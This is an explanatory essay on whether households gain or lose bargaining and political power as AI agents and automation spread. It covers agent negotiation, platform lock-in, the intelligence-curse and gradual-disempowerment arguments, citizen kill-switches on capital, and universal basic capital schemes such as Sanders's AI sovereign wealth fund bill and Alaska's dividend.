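*The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, gives the lower cost of using markets as the main reason to expect ordinary people to gain from AI agents. The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued in 1937 that the costs of using a market, such as learning prices, negotiating and writing contracts, explain much of how economies are organised. Agents can do this work at very low cost. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that automated agents settled negotiations almost instantly and at little cost compared with people.

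Suppose a household could save $60 a year on broadband by spending three hours comparing offers and making calls. If it values its time at $25 an hour, the effort costs $75 and isn't worth it. An agent that does the job for $1 of compute leaves the household $59 better off, and a weaker agent that saves only $50 for the same $1 leaves it $49 better off. In cases like this, having any competent agent matters far more than having the best one.

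Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to be adopted early in several kinds of market, including ones where one side has much more experience than the other. Someone buys a home perhaps once a decade from people who sell them every day, and an agent could draw on data from millions of similar sales. The researchers also think agents would be hard to exploit in markets where sellers profit from customers' mistakes, such as phone contracts that people choose because they misjudge how much they will use their phones. Since an agent doesn't get tired, it could start negotiating a summer rental 18 months ahead and keep many conversations going at once. One of the five authors works for Amazon, which has an interest in how agents shop, though the chapter openly criticizes agents that platforms run.

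The two views conflict less than they seem to. Differences between agents affect how the gains from a trade are divided, while cheap agents increase the number of trades and the total gains. A household with a weak agent can lose bargaining power to its landlord and still be better off than it was with no agent. People with weak agents are most likely to benefit when many sellers compete, because a weak agent that gets prices from twenty sellers may get a better deal than a skilled negotiator who can deal with only one.

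### When the savings disappear

Some of the gains vanish once everyone has an agent. An applicant who uses AI to send 200 tailored job applications has an advantage until other applicants do the same, and then employers receive more applications than they can read. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to respond by charging for messages or listings, which would bring back some of the transaction costs that agents had removed. Sellers can also make prices harder to compare. Prices for the same product largely failed to converge after the internet arrived, although many economists had expected them to.

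Bargaining with AI could become an arms race in compute. Suppose a household and a company dispute $1,000, and each one's share equals its share of the total compute used in the dispute. If both pay the same price for compute, a standard result in contest theory is that each will spend $250. They split the $1,000 evenly, as they would have if neither had spent anything, but half of it has gone on compute. If the company gets its compute at half the household's cost, the household's share falls to a third. After paying for compute, the household keeps $111 and the company keeps $444. The lower cost of inference in data centres would then become a bargaining advantage.

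So far there is little sign of an arms race in simple haggling. When Liang and Xu let GPT-5.2 reason for longer, the talks were shorter but the split did not change. An arms race is more likely in lawsuits, insurance claims and tax disputes, where reading another thousand pages can turn up something that decides the case.

Sellers can also refuse to deal with outside agents. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that users bring with them from "bowling-shoe" agents that a platform lends its visitors. The platform's agent is easy to use and may work better on that site, but it can't compare prices on other sites. If a platform admits only its own agent, users lose most of the benefit of owning one.

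Amazon has gone to court to block an AI agent that shops on users' behalf, made by the AI search company Perplexity. A March 2026 ruling temporarily barred the agent from Amazon's site (PYMNTS, *Appeals Court Overturns Ban on Perplexity AI Shopping Agents on Amazon*, 2026). On 4 August the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban because it thought Amazon was unlikely to win its claim under computer hacking laws (Law360, *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*). It reasoned that the user, not Perplexity, accesses the site through the agent (Rijo, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, 2026). Amazon called the tool "uniquely reckless" and asked the full court to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again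 Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

The same reasoning should apply at least as well to an agent that runs on the user's own computer. But the ruling concerned a temporary ban. It removes one legal argument but doesn't require any shop to accept agents. Sellers can still try to detect and block them, or close their users' accounts, as Resy has threatened to do. The history of ad blockers suggests that this has a downside for sellers. Gamba and colleagues report that about 6 to 7% of high-traffic websites tried to detect blockers, and that when *Forbes* shut out readers who used them, it lost engagement, mostly from its less loyal readers. A small shop that turned agents away would probably lose customers too. Amazon could do it with less risk, since many people would shop there anyway.

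*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) concedes that better-resourced people may dominate others through their agents, but argues that agents could also greatly reduce online platforms' power over their users. That reduction depends on agents being able to move between platforms. In Walsh's *Who will own the AI agent economy?*, Ramesh Raskar of the MIT Media Lab guesses that nine out of ten possible paths lead to agents under corporate control. Raskar leads a project to keep the market open and offers no calculation for the figure. People could also be locked in without any ban, if they can't take their agents' memory with them.

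### Which kinds of ownership improve the terms

Owning the agent software, its memory and its instructions seems to give a household the most bargaining power for its money. The household can compare sellers, keep its budget private, decide how long to wait for a better offer and choose a model for each job. A buyer who paid 2% more for a $30,000 car because of a weak model would lose $600, while a month of a leading provider's service costs $20 to $100. It would make sense to rent the best model for buying a car and use a home model for negotiating a broadband contract.

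Owning weights and hardware mainly improves a household's terms with AI providers. By the formula, the price falls by half of what the home model is worth if no rival provider offers something better and the provider sets a separate price for each household. Where providers compete hard, the hardware adds little bargaining power, but it protects the household if competition breaks down. Shares in an AI company don't lower the price of AI or improve anyone's agent, but the income from them could make it easier to turn down a bad job.

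No experiment has measured exactly how large the capability gap can be before owning an agent stops helping, but the evidence shows that the agent must at least follow its instructions reliably. In Liang and Xu's tests, the weakest group of models accepted deals that lost money for one side 19.2% of the time, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the best. Nearly all of those failures came from two older models that don't reason before answering. A simple program that checks each deal against a spending limit would catch many of them.

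Above that level, an owned agent is worth having as long as the household loses less by using it against a stronger opponent than it would lose by other means. If a marketplace's own agent steers people to products that cost 5% more, an independent agent that bargains 2% worse still leaves them ahead. For chores that people would otherwise skip, the owned agent can be much weaker than its opponent and still be worth using. The gap has to be much smaller for a salary, a house or a legal claim, where a few percent is a lot of money and the other side can afford to spend heavily.

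The models that households can run have improved a lot. OpenAI's o3 was the best all-round negotiator in *The Automated but Risky Game*, and by February 2026 a 35-billion-parameter model that could run on a good gaming graphics card scored about as well as o3 on general benchmarks, though that doesn't prove it would negotiate as well. The companies that households negotiate with also have better models now, and a household can't tell from the price it paid how much it lost to them. The employees in *Project Deal* could compare their results across four copies of the same market, and most of them still rated the deals as fair.

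## Political power when labour is worth less

Ordinary people bargain with governments as well as with landlords and employers. They can vote, and they can also strike, evade taxes or refuse to serve in the army, so rulers who depend on them have a reason to keep them reasonably content. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine fear that advanced AI will remove that reason. They set out the case in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays, and Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, made a broader version of it. In outline, the argument is:

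1. Governments and companies have shared power and wealth with ordinary people partly because they needed them as workers, soldiers and taxpayers.
2. Advanced AI could end that need.
3. Those in charge could then cut any income they had promised people, at little cost to themselves.
4. People therefore need something else that they can withhold.

Supporters of individual ownership can add that AI, or the machines it runs on, could be that thing.

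Kulveit and colleagues think being needed may protect people more than elections do. Tax offices rely on most people paying without being forced, soldiers and police can refuse an order, and officials can bend a rule that makes no sense in a particular case. As labour loses value, Drago and Laine expect a small number of states, companies and rich individuals to keep control, at least for a while. Kulveit and colleagues think even they could lose it, because firms and governments that leave decisions to faster AI systems will outcompete those that don't. In their milder scenario, people stay well off, living on shares or state payments, but have less and less say in decisions. The paper also cites Beren Millidge's point that owning capital doesn't preserve power when an economy grows fast. England's landed aristocracy started the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost influence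 to entrepreneurs.

### Whether being needed produced democracy

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine draw on work by MacInnes and colleagues, who argue that states must adopt whatever social structure lets them compete with other states. Bronze was scarce, so only a small, chariot-riding elite could fight with it, and that elite dominated everyone else. Iron was common enough to arm large infantries, and power and wealth then spread more widely. Trammell and Ho describe a similar process in the industrial era. Factory work drew people into cities and made it worth teaching them to read, which made it easier for them to organise and strike for political representation.

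But a state can need people and still give them no power. The Soviet Union depended on its workers and soldiers as heavily as any democracy did and allowed them almost no say. India gave every adult the vote in 1950, when few Indians paid income tax, although the independence campaign had used strikes and boycotts. Being needed seems to help people mainly when they can organise. Drago and Laine accept that culture and institutions have their own momentum, and claim only that incentives tend to prevail in the long run.

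### How much a strike would still cost

Whether AI ends the need for workers depends on whether it stays a tool that people use or becomes able to do the work alone. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, give an example of a formula that covers both cases. It combines human thinking work (H) and AI into a total amount of thinking work (S):

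S = (β × H^ω + (1 − β) × AI^ω)^(1/ω)

Here β is the weight on human work, and ω measures how easily AI can replace it. Production needs both AI and human work if ω is negative, but can run on AI alone if ω is positive. The table applies the formula to illustrative numbers, with equal weights and 100 times as much AI as human work.

| ω | Human share of the income from thinking work | Thinking work lost if every person stopped |
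|---|---|---|
| −1 (AI is a tool) | 99% | 100% |
| 0.5 (AI can replace people, imperfectly) | 9% | 17% |
| 1 (AI is a perfect replacement) | 1% | 1% |

People can therefore lose most of their share of income but keep some of their power. In the middle row they earn only 9% of the income, but a general strike would stop 17% of the work, which no government could easily ignore. In the bottom row, a strike would have almost no effect.

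Growiec and colleagues also model a transition in which AI can do some essential tasks alone while others still need people, and they note that machines may take longer to replace manual work than mental work. The workers who do the remaining tasks could be very powerful. A few thousand electricians who keep data centres running might be able to win concessions long after most office workers no longer could, though they would probably use that power for their own benefit.

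Some jobs may survive because customers prefer a person. Drago and Laine reply that most parents would want a human teacher, but a government that gains nothing from educated workers has less reason to pay for schools. They assume that voters who want schools no longer have much influence, so their reply depends on the claim that political power follows economic value. Oil states offer a partial test of this claim.

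### Oil money and democracy

Some governments, which political scientists call rentier states, get much of their revenue from oil or minerals and gain little from making their citizens more productive. According to Drago and Laine, oil provides about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. In 2022 corporate taxes brought in 11.5% of revenue in the average country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich states. Drago and Laine treat a rise in this share towards oil-state levels as the sign that governments are coming to depend on AI companies in the same way.

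*What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2013) reviews research on oil and democracy. One analysis, which pooled 29 studies, found that oil had a clear negative effect on democracy. No country with high oil and gas income had moved from dictatorship to democracy since 1960. The strongest finding is that oil helps dictatorships last. There are few oil-rich democracies to study, and the results for them conflict. Some studies find that oil makes democracies more stable, some find no effect, and some find that it can contribute to their breakdown in poorer countries.

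Researchers also disagree about whether oil is the cause. Haber and Menaldo (2009), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed individual countries over long periods and found that growing dependence on resources did not undermine democracy. According to Ross's review, Andersen and Ross (2012) re-examined that work in *The Big Oil Change* and concluded that oil began to obstruct democracy only after the 1970s, when governments in developing countries nationalised the industry and started to keep the profits that foreign companies had been taking.

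That detail suggests that income from AI would free a government from depending on its citizens only if the government could collect it. A country whose AI comes from foreign companies might collect very little. The size of the profits also seems to matter. According to *Oil "Rents" and Political Development*, only oil that is cheap to produce and highly profitable is associated with bad political outcomes. Competition among AI providers could keep their profits low, although Growiec and colleagues expect the income to go to the owners of chips and robots instead.

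The evidence on taxes is suggestive but thin. Ross describes the cross-country correlations as "somewhat fragile". In a field experiment in Indonesia, Laura Paler found that people the experiment treated as taxpayers monitored officials more closely, while those it treated as receiving a windfall did not.

Oil money has also had very different effects under rulers who were equally independent of taxpayers. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person from 1995 to 2014, and each had been under a single autocrat since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child mortality in Oman fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births, but infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose work Drago and Laine cite, attribute the difference to the threat of revolt, which pushed some rulers to buy support with welfare. Drago and Laine answer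 that a ruler could go back on such a bargain, and that AI surveillance and drones would make rulers fear revolt much less. Oman's welfare state has nonetheless lasted for decades.

Norway avoided the problem differently. It had a stable democracy, a competent civil service and little corruption before it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth over $300,000 per citizen. Masi (2024) similarly found that resource income weakened states' ability to raise taxes, except where institutions constrained the executive. So the oil evidence gives people in dictatorships good reason to worry, and people in established democracies less. It can't show what happens when a government no longer needs human soldiers or officials, because even the richest oil state still employs them.

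### Why pensioners still get paid

Every rich country pays large sums to people whose work it hardly needs, such as the elderly, the disabled and the destitute. Trammell and Ho make this the main reply to the argument that people lose political power when their labour is worth less. They see nothing that prevents a society from paying unproductive people indefinitely. Rich people already pay for such transfers because other taxpayers fund a legal system that punishes anyone who evades tax, and each taxpayer helps fund that system because the others would punish them if they refused.

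Voters can defend these payments without a strike. In 2025 the British government proposed tightening the rules for a disability benefit, then dropped the change after more than a hundred of its own MPs threatened to oppose it. The claimants had little economic leverage, but they had votes, relatives and public sympathy.

Growth would make the payments easier to afford. American workers receive about 60% of national income. If AI took over all their work and the economy stayed the same size, replacing their pay would cost 60% of national income. If the economy grew fivefold, the same pay would cost 12%, and Italy and France already spend a larger share than that on public pensions. However, Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI companies might bid up the price of land and energy until people could no longer maintain their standard of living on the same income.

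The comparison with pensioners is weakest on who pays. Today a working majority supports a retired minority that it expects to join. After full automation, a small group of owners would support nearly everyone else and would never expect to need that support themselves. The majority could still outvote them, so the outcome would depend on whether the government, and the police and army that enforce its taxes, stayed accountable to voters. Trammell and Ho imagine a "philanthropic equilibrium", in which robot owners make yearly gifts to the public because each expects to lose the others' cooperation by stopping. They recognise that a change in relations among the owners could end it, and they know of nobody who proposes relying on it.

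Kulveit and colleagues think that paying citizens from taxes on AI could weaken their political power further, because they would depend on the state for income when the state no longer depended on them for revenue.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that people would resist this process. He criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* for modelling the forces that speed it up but not those that would slow it down, such as unions, protest movements and political backlash. Today's threatened workers are often skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than earlier ones. But his examples also show why it matters whether employers still need the workers. The Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, failed to stop the machines. Hollywood's writers, who struck in 2023, won limits on AI use while the studios still needed their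 scripts. Jedlička also expects people whose jobs depend on the AI industry to side with it, so resistance would meet opposition from other citizens as well as from owners.

### Switches in place of strikes

Trammell and Ho describe an extreme way to give people something to withhold. The state would transfer valuable machines and buildings to individual citizens and fit each asset with a device that let its owner redirect it, shut it down or destroy it. Citizens could then turn off machines as workers now stop work. Trammell and Ho admit that the proposal might sound "cartoonish" and that a badly designed version would be extremely dangerous. They use it mainly to show how far control over capital could go.

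Suppose payments to citizens cost the owners of the other machines 12% of all output, citizens hold switches on 40% of the machines, and output falls in proportion to the number of machines turned off. If the owners ended the payments, they would save 12% of output for as long as the cut lasted. Citizens could cause a loss greater than that saving by keeping more than 12% of all machines off for just as long, which would take a little over 30% of the switch holders. A short protest would be much weaker, since turning off every switched machine for three months would reduce that year's output by 10%, less than the owners would save in the first year.

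If people threatened to switch off their machines, they would have to be able to keep them off for a long time. They would still need food and electricity, so farms and power stations would have to keep running. Each owner would also be tempted to leave the sacrifice to others, since switching off one machine would make almost no difference and the owner would probably lose its income.

The switches would also have to survive interference. If a switch shuts down a machine by sending it a message, whoever controls the network can block the message. Engineers could instead make the machine run only while it kept receiving permission from the switch's holder, so that blocking the network would stop it. But then an attacker or an ordinary internet failure could also stop it. Any design that makes the switches harder for a government to disable is likely to make accidental shutdowns more common.

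Hackers or a hostile state might steal enough keys to stop a country's economy, and poor people might sell theirs. The 30% of holders who could protect everyone's income could also threaten a shutdown to overturn an election they had lost. The rules could require a majority of holders to agree before any machine stopped, exempt hospitals and water supplies, and forbid the sale of keys. But someone would have to count the holders' votes, and citizens would again depend on an official process that the people in power might corrupt.

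The switches would also give citizens less power as the economy grew. If owners doubled the stock of machines without switches every year, the 40% would fall to 25% after one year, 14% after two and under 8% after three. Citizens could still defend a fixed payment, because the machines they could stop would still produce more than the payment cost, but they could not defend one that grew with the economy. To keep their power, they would need switches on a share of all new machines, which only a law could guarantee. Companies could respond by building their machines in countries without such a law.

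Trammell and Ho give three reasons why a state might hand out control over capital instead of cash to buy it. People might save too little of the cash or invest it badly. Widely spread control could also protect people who hold none, as the American Founders believed widespread gun ownership did. And a state could fit devices like the switches more cheaply, or at least more quickly, than millions of small shareholders could get them by asking. A government that no longer needed its citizens would have little reason to hand out control, so the best time to do so would be while most people still had work to withhold.

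### What a home AI can withhold

A household that switched off its own gaming card would inconvenience only itself, because companies and governments don't depend on the card and can copy any open model it runs. Growiec and colleagues expect physical machines, including chips and robots, to limit production once AI can do every essential task, so whoever controls those machines would have the leverage. Households with their own AI would come close to being able to shut down production only if firms rented a large amount of computing from them and couldn't easily replace it.

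Owning AI could still help people organise. In June 2026 one letter from the US government led Anthropic to switch off a model for all its customers, and a government facing a mass shutdown of machines could order providers to cut off the people planning it. A model running at home would keep working, so its owner could still use it to check official claims or draft legal complaints. Kulveit and colleagues make a related proposal for AI delegates that would argue for people's interests and keep pace with faster institutions. But they regard most limits on AI's influence as temporary measures and say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing disempowerment.

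*The Intelligence Curse*, by Drago and Laine, proposes a three-part remedy centred on wider access to AI. They would first protect against AI-enabled catastrophes, with measures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and rewriting insecure software, because they expect a disaster to prompt governments to centralise control of AI. They would then spread AI widely through open models, agents tuned to individual users and, eventually, "a GPU in every home". Finally, they would strengthen democratic institutions with campaign finance reform, faster courts and legislatures, and perhaps a public investment fund or a constitutional duty to meet basic needs. They describe wider use of AI as a way to keep people economically relevant for longer, but not as a permanent fix.

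Institutions seem to matter most. Drago and Laine themselves say that democracy is probably a precondition for escaping the curse in the long run. Home AI on its own would be closer to bronze weapons, which favoured the few, than to iron ones, which spread power more widely, since a household can run a capable model but a state or a large company can run thousands of copies of a better one.

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Use of Knowledge in (AGI) Society*, suggest that people could also withhold what they know. Much useful knowledge never reaches the internet, such as which neighbours would use a new coffee shop, and people could keep it in agents they own and train. Drago and Laine said they planned to build such models, so they have a stake in the idea. Under their proposal, owning an agent's memory has a political value that owning a graphics card lacks, because nobody can get the memory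 elsewhere. How long that value lasts depends on how quickly others can learn the same things. A group of nurses might hold the only good record of how their wards really run, and the hospital would need it until its own AI had observed enough shifts.

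## Giving everyone income-earning capital

Running an AI at home brings a household almost no income, and economists who expect AI to replace workers expect a growing share of national income to go to the owners of machines rather than to wages. Universal basic capital would give every citizen some of that income by making them an owner. Its supporters have long disagreed about what rights owners should have, including whether they could sell their capital.

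### The older case for spreading assets

The Scottish politician Noel Skelton coined the phrase "property-owning democracy" in 1923, as a conservative answer to socialism. The economist James Meade built a theory around it in *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property* (1964), which imagined machines taking over most production while a few people owned the machines. Industry would need few workers, wages would fall, and many people would become servants to the rich, in what he called a "Brave New Capitalists' Paradise". Meade thought that unions could raise wages only by reducing employment further, and that income taxes high enough to fund benefits for everyone would discourage work and saving. So he wanted to change who owned the property. He proposed an inheritance tax that rose with the amount the heir had already received, which would encourage rich people to leave money to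 those who had little. He also wanted the state to own some capital and pay out the income as a dividend.

The American philosopher John Rawls borrowed the phrase in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and explained it more fully in *Justice as Fairness* (2001). In his view, a welfare state lets a small class own nearly all productive property and then compensates the losers. Rawls objected that the owners would also dominate politics. He wanted people to start out with both property and "human capital", meaning education and skills. If AI makes skills much less valuable, people would need a good deal more property than Rawls had in mind.

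In *The Capitalist Manifesto* (1958), the corporate lawyer Louis Kelso and the philosopher Mortimer Adler argued that machines already did most of the productive work, so wages alone could not distribute the output fairly. Their next book, *The New Capitalists* (1961), proposed insured loans that would let people without savings buy newly issued shares and repay the debt from dividends. If $10,000 of shares paid $800 a year and the loan carried 5% interest, the dividends would clear the debt in about twenty years. Kelso created the employee stock ownership plan based on this idea, and American companies still use it. But the method depends on dividends, and fast-growing technology companies usually pay little or none.

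Bruce Ackerman and Anne Alstott, two law professors, preferred a single large payment. In *The Stakeholder Society* (1999) they proposed giving $80,000, about $160,000 in 2026 money, to young Americans who had finished high school. Recipients could spend it on a degree, a business or a car. A 2% yearly tax on larger fortunes would pay for it at first, and recipients who could afford to would repay the money at death. Ackerman and Alstott knew that some would waste the money, but thought that treating people as free adults meant letting them choose.

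### Cash, services, funds and shares

Current proposals would give people either the income from capital or the capital itself. Trammell and Ho compare this choice to the one between giving poor people cash and giving them food stamps.

Trammell and Ho rank policies by control of capital, placing basic income below a sovereign wealth fund, which is a state-owned investment fund. They place universal basic capital above both because citizens hold the shares and votes themselves. They leave out basic services, which would directly supply everyone's needs, including food and housing. Services would presumably sit next to basic income, since citizens would own nothing and would also have less say over what they received. Unlike a tax, which might not reach a company that moves abroad, a fund would keep collecting dividends from it.

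More control over their capital doesn't always leave small savers better off. A large fund can invest in private companies that small savers can't, and it can cast its votes as a block. Trammell and Ho suggest that managing small investors' money could be a natural monopoly, a service that one large organisation provides more cheaply than many competitors.

In theory, dividing capital equally and taxing it to fund equal payments can produce the same incomes. In the fully automated economy that Growiec and colleagues model, physical capital such as chips and robots eventually earns nearly all income. People would have equal incomes if the state divided this capital equally, or if it left the capital with its owners, taxed away all the income and paid it out equally. The researchers expect the two methods to work differently in practice. Owners who pay a tax have reasons to hide their capital,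 move it abroad or lobby for payments that grow more slowly than profits, while people who each own a share of the capital get a rising income without politicians having to raise it.

Growiec and colleagues warn that this advantage would collapse if people could buy and sell their holdings. Ackerman and Alstott would have found a ban on such trades hard to accept. A share that its holder can never sell, borrow against or leave to a child is more like a pension than property, and it wouldn't help someone who urgently needs $5,000. A waiting period before sales would be a compromise, but it would only delay the problem, because people who are poor when it ends would still have the strongest reasons to sell.

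### The proposals

Berggruen and Gardels, in *Universal Basic Capital*, propose individual accounts inside large, professionally managed funds. Their preferred model is Australia's superannuation system, which has invested compulsory contributions from workers and employers since 1992 and now holds about $4.2 trillion, more than the country's yearly output. But because contributions come from wages, people who lose their jobs to AI would stop building up savings. Berggruen and Gardels accept that a scheme for everyone would need another source of money. They considered a 1% tax on companies' revenue from personal data in California, which would have raised $434 million on 2021 figures, or about $14 for each adult in the state.

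They see the savings accounts for children that Congress created in 2025, known as Trump Accounts, as an early form of basic capital. The government deposits $1,000 for eligible children, and a fund invests it in the stock market until they turn 18. At a 4% return after inflation, the deposit would grow to about $2,000. But families may add up to $5,000 a year, and if parents added the full amount every year, their child would have about $130,000. Accounts open to everyone can therefore widen inequality if rich families are free to add that much.

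Gardels, in *Address ‘Affordability’ By Spreading AI Wealth Around*, suggests funding these accounts with a yearly levy of 1% of the market value of large technology companies, which they could pay in shares. The state would pass the shares on to people's accounts, so Gardels calls the plan individualist rather than socialist. That description doesn't fit another plan in the essay, in which large companies would give a sovereign wealth fund shares worth 2% of their value each year. Every adult who voted in elections would receive a claim linked to the whole stock market and would have to hold it for at least 20 years. If nobody withdrew anything, the fund would own about a third of those companies after 20 years.

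OpenAI's plan for a "Public Wealth Fund", published in April 2026, is much vaguer. *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the company's ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory". The fund would hold shares in AI companies and the wider economy and pay the returns directly to citizens. The Decoder, a technology news site, noted that OpenAI left the financing to later talks between policymakers and AI companies. A commentary, *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success*, quotes a *Financial Times* report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had discussed a public stake of about 5% in the company with the Trump administration. Altman wanted other leading AI companies to give up the same share.

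California has ordered studies but has not set up a fund. The California Governor's Office press release *Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order to prepare workers and businesses* (2026) listed "universal basic capital concepts" among the policies the state would explore. *Executive Order N-6-26* (State of California, 2026) doesn't use that phrase, but it tells officials to look at shares as a form of severance pay, ways to help workers own their companies, and programmes that would direct some AI companies' revenue towards socially useful AI. These measures would mostly help people who have, or recently had, an employer, and would give nothing to someone who has never had a job.

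The most detailed proposal is US Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced in June 2026. It covers companies with more than $200 million a year in revenue from AI services, data centres, AI chips or advanced robots. The bill would tax each company by making it issue enough new shares to give the US Treasury half of the company, so a founder who held 20% before the tax would hold 10% after it. Companies that also do other business would have to split off their AI operations within 90 days.

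A commission of seven people would vote the government's shares and place directors on company boards. The president would nominate the commissioners from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, with no more than four from one party, and the Senate would confirm them. The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter. Its goals would include workers' welfare, public safety and the environment as well as solvency, and its directors could pursue these even at the expense of other shareholders. With half the votes, the commission could block almost any decision that needs a shareholder majority, but it would need the support of at least a few other shareholders to pass one.

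| Proposal | Who would hold the shares | Could a citizen sell them? | Who would vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berggruen and Gardels's accounts | Managed funds, for individual account holders | After a waiting period in most versions | Not specified; fund managers normally vote |
| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund | A national fund | No, citizens would receive only the returns | Not specified |
| California's order | Workers, if the studies lead to a policy | Would depend on the scheme | Would depend on the scheme |
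| Sanders's bill | A trust fund in the Treasury | No | The seven commissioners |

Trammell and Ho rank universal basic capital above a state fund because it would give citizens their own votes as shareholders, but none of these proposals clearly does that. Berggruen and Gardels come closest to proposing individual ownership, but they don't discuss voting. The company that runs an ordinary index fund votes on its customers' behalf, so a scheme built on such funds would give a few large asset managers more influence.

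### What a stake would pay

The amounts per person are small unless the public owns a very large part of the economy. Five percent of a company worth $1.75 trillion is $87.5 billion, or about $257 for each of 340 million Americans. At a 4% return, that pays about $10 a year.

Bernie Sanders's Senate office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that half the combined value of the companies covered by the bill would be $7 trillion. The table uses that estimate, which implies a total value of $14 trillion.

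| Public stake | Total value | Value per person | Yearly income at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of one $1.75 trillion company | $87.5 billion | $257 | $10 |
| 5% of companies worth $14 trillion | $700 billion | $2,059 | $82 |
| 50% of companies worth $14 trillion | $7 trillion | $20,588 | $824 |
| Enough to pay $12,000 a year each | $102 trillion | $300,000 | $12,000 |

The amount in the last row is more than three times the United States' yearly output and more than the value of all the companies on its stock exchanges. For a half share of AI companies to reach it, those companies would have to become almost fifteen times as valuable. The fund could also reach it by reinvesting everything it earned. Starting from $7 trillion, that would take about 68 years at 4% a year, or 28 years at 10%, and nobody would receive a dividend in the meantime.

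A country could do this more cheaply by borrowing Ackerman and Alstott's idea of paying people when they come of age. About four million Americans turn 21 each year, and giving each of them $300,000 would cost $1.2 trillion annually, or roughly 4% of national output. If recipients could not spend the capital and it returned to the fund when they died, the scheme could eventually pay for itself. But everyone older than 21 when it began would get nothing, and they are the people whose careers AI is most likely to interrupt.

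Sanders's office promises more than $1,000 a person because the bill allows the government to pay out 5% of the fund's value each year. But the bill doesn't guarantee any cheque. Congress would have to approve the spending each year and could divide it between payments and services such as health care. It is unclear where the cash would come from. The bill bars payouts that would require the government to sell shares, and AI companies mostly reinvest their profits or still lose money. Unless they started paying large dividends, Congress would have to borrow or find the money elsewhere. The $7 trillion estimate uses share prices from before the tax, and investors would probably pay less for companies that had to break up and pursue goals other than profit.

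Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged Sanders's bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, although the general idea has supporters in both parties and in the industry. Columbia Gorge News, an Oregon newspaper, reported critics' warnings that the tax would handicap American AI companies and drive work abroad. The bill would still treat many companies that moved their headquarters abroad as American for tax purposes. Growiec and colleagues describe another defence, which bases companies' contributions on their sales in the country so that relocating would not reduce what they owed. Gardels doubts that AI companies would leave, since Europe is less friendly to the industry and China is a strategic rival.

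### When AI profits could pay for a basic income

Growth in AI could make the sums larger. In *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, Nayebi (2025), a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimates how much AI would have to raise productivity to fund a basic income. The payment would be worth 11% of US national output, or about $12,000 a year for each adult. With the share of AI income that the government would capture under current taxes, AI would have to make machines 5.6 times as productive as today's automation at the tasks they can already do. If the government captured a third, through taxes or ownership, the figure would be 3.2 times.

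Nayebi's result depends on the assumptions that machines can do 42% of all tasks, that this share never rises, and that AI creates no new kinds of job. It also assumes that running costs take 60% of AI income, a figure based on OpenAI's profit margins, and that the government receives 14.5% of what is left, based on the tax rate that large American companies actually paid. Finally, the model treats tasks as hard to substitute for one another, so work that still needs people limits how much the economy gains from better machines.

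At the low end of those figures, the government would collect 14.5% of the 40% of AI income left after costs, or 5.8% of AI income. To raise 11% of national output from that, AI income would have to equal 190% of national output, which is impossible because AI income is part of national output. So at current tax rates, no improvement in AI could fund the payment this way. At one-third capture, AI income would have to reach 83% of national output, which is possible but would leave little for workers in an economy where machines do only 42% of the tasks. These results strengthen Nayebi's main conclusion that what the public can claim matters at least as much as how capable AI becomes.

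An earlier version of the paper gave dates ranging from 2028, if AI's productivity doubled every year, to 2052, if it doubled every ten years. The current version says the model is not a forecast. A payment of 5% of output would need much lower AI productivity, about 1.9 times today's level at one-third capture.

Nayebi also finds that competition makes the payment harder to fund. A monopoly earns larger profits for the government to tax or share, and the productivity required to fund the payment rises steeply as the number of AI companies goes from one to about five. But customers pay for a monopoly's profits through higher prices. A public fund that owned half of every large AI company would have a reason to prefer weak competition, and citizens could lose part of their gains as owners by paying more for AI. Sanders's bill would forbid the commission to use its votes to coordinate competing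 companies, but each company's managers would still know that their rivals had the same main owner.

### Alaska's dividend

The best-known scheme of this kind is in Alaska, which put part of its oil income into a permanent fund in 1976. Every resident who has lived there for a full year gets an equal dividend, and the state constitution bars politicians from spending the fund's principal. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the payments did not reduce overall employment, though somewhat more people worked part time.

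Alaskans have little control over the size of the cheque. For decades a formula based on the fund's earnings set the amount. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker, facing a budget crisis after oil prices fell, vetoed about half of that year's dividend money, and the state's Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that he had the power to do so. Politicians have argued over the amount every year since. According to Sanders's bill, the dividend was $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. The first dividend, in 1982, was also $1,000, which bought more than three times as much then as it did in 2025.

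The fund holds more than $80 billion, over $100,000 for each resident, and the state withdraws about 5% of its value each year, or roughly $5,000 a person. In 2025 each resident received $1,000, and the remaining four fifths or so went to the state budget. Residents also benefited from public services and from having no state income tax. But a right to $1,000 from a fund that could pay $5,000 is a weak form of ownership, and Sanders's bill would give Congress the same discretion over how to divide a much larger sum.

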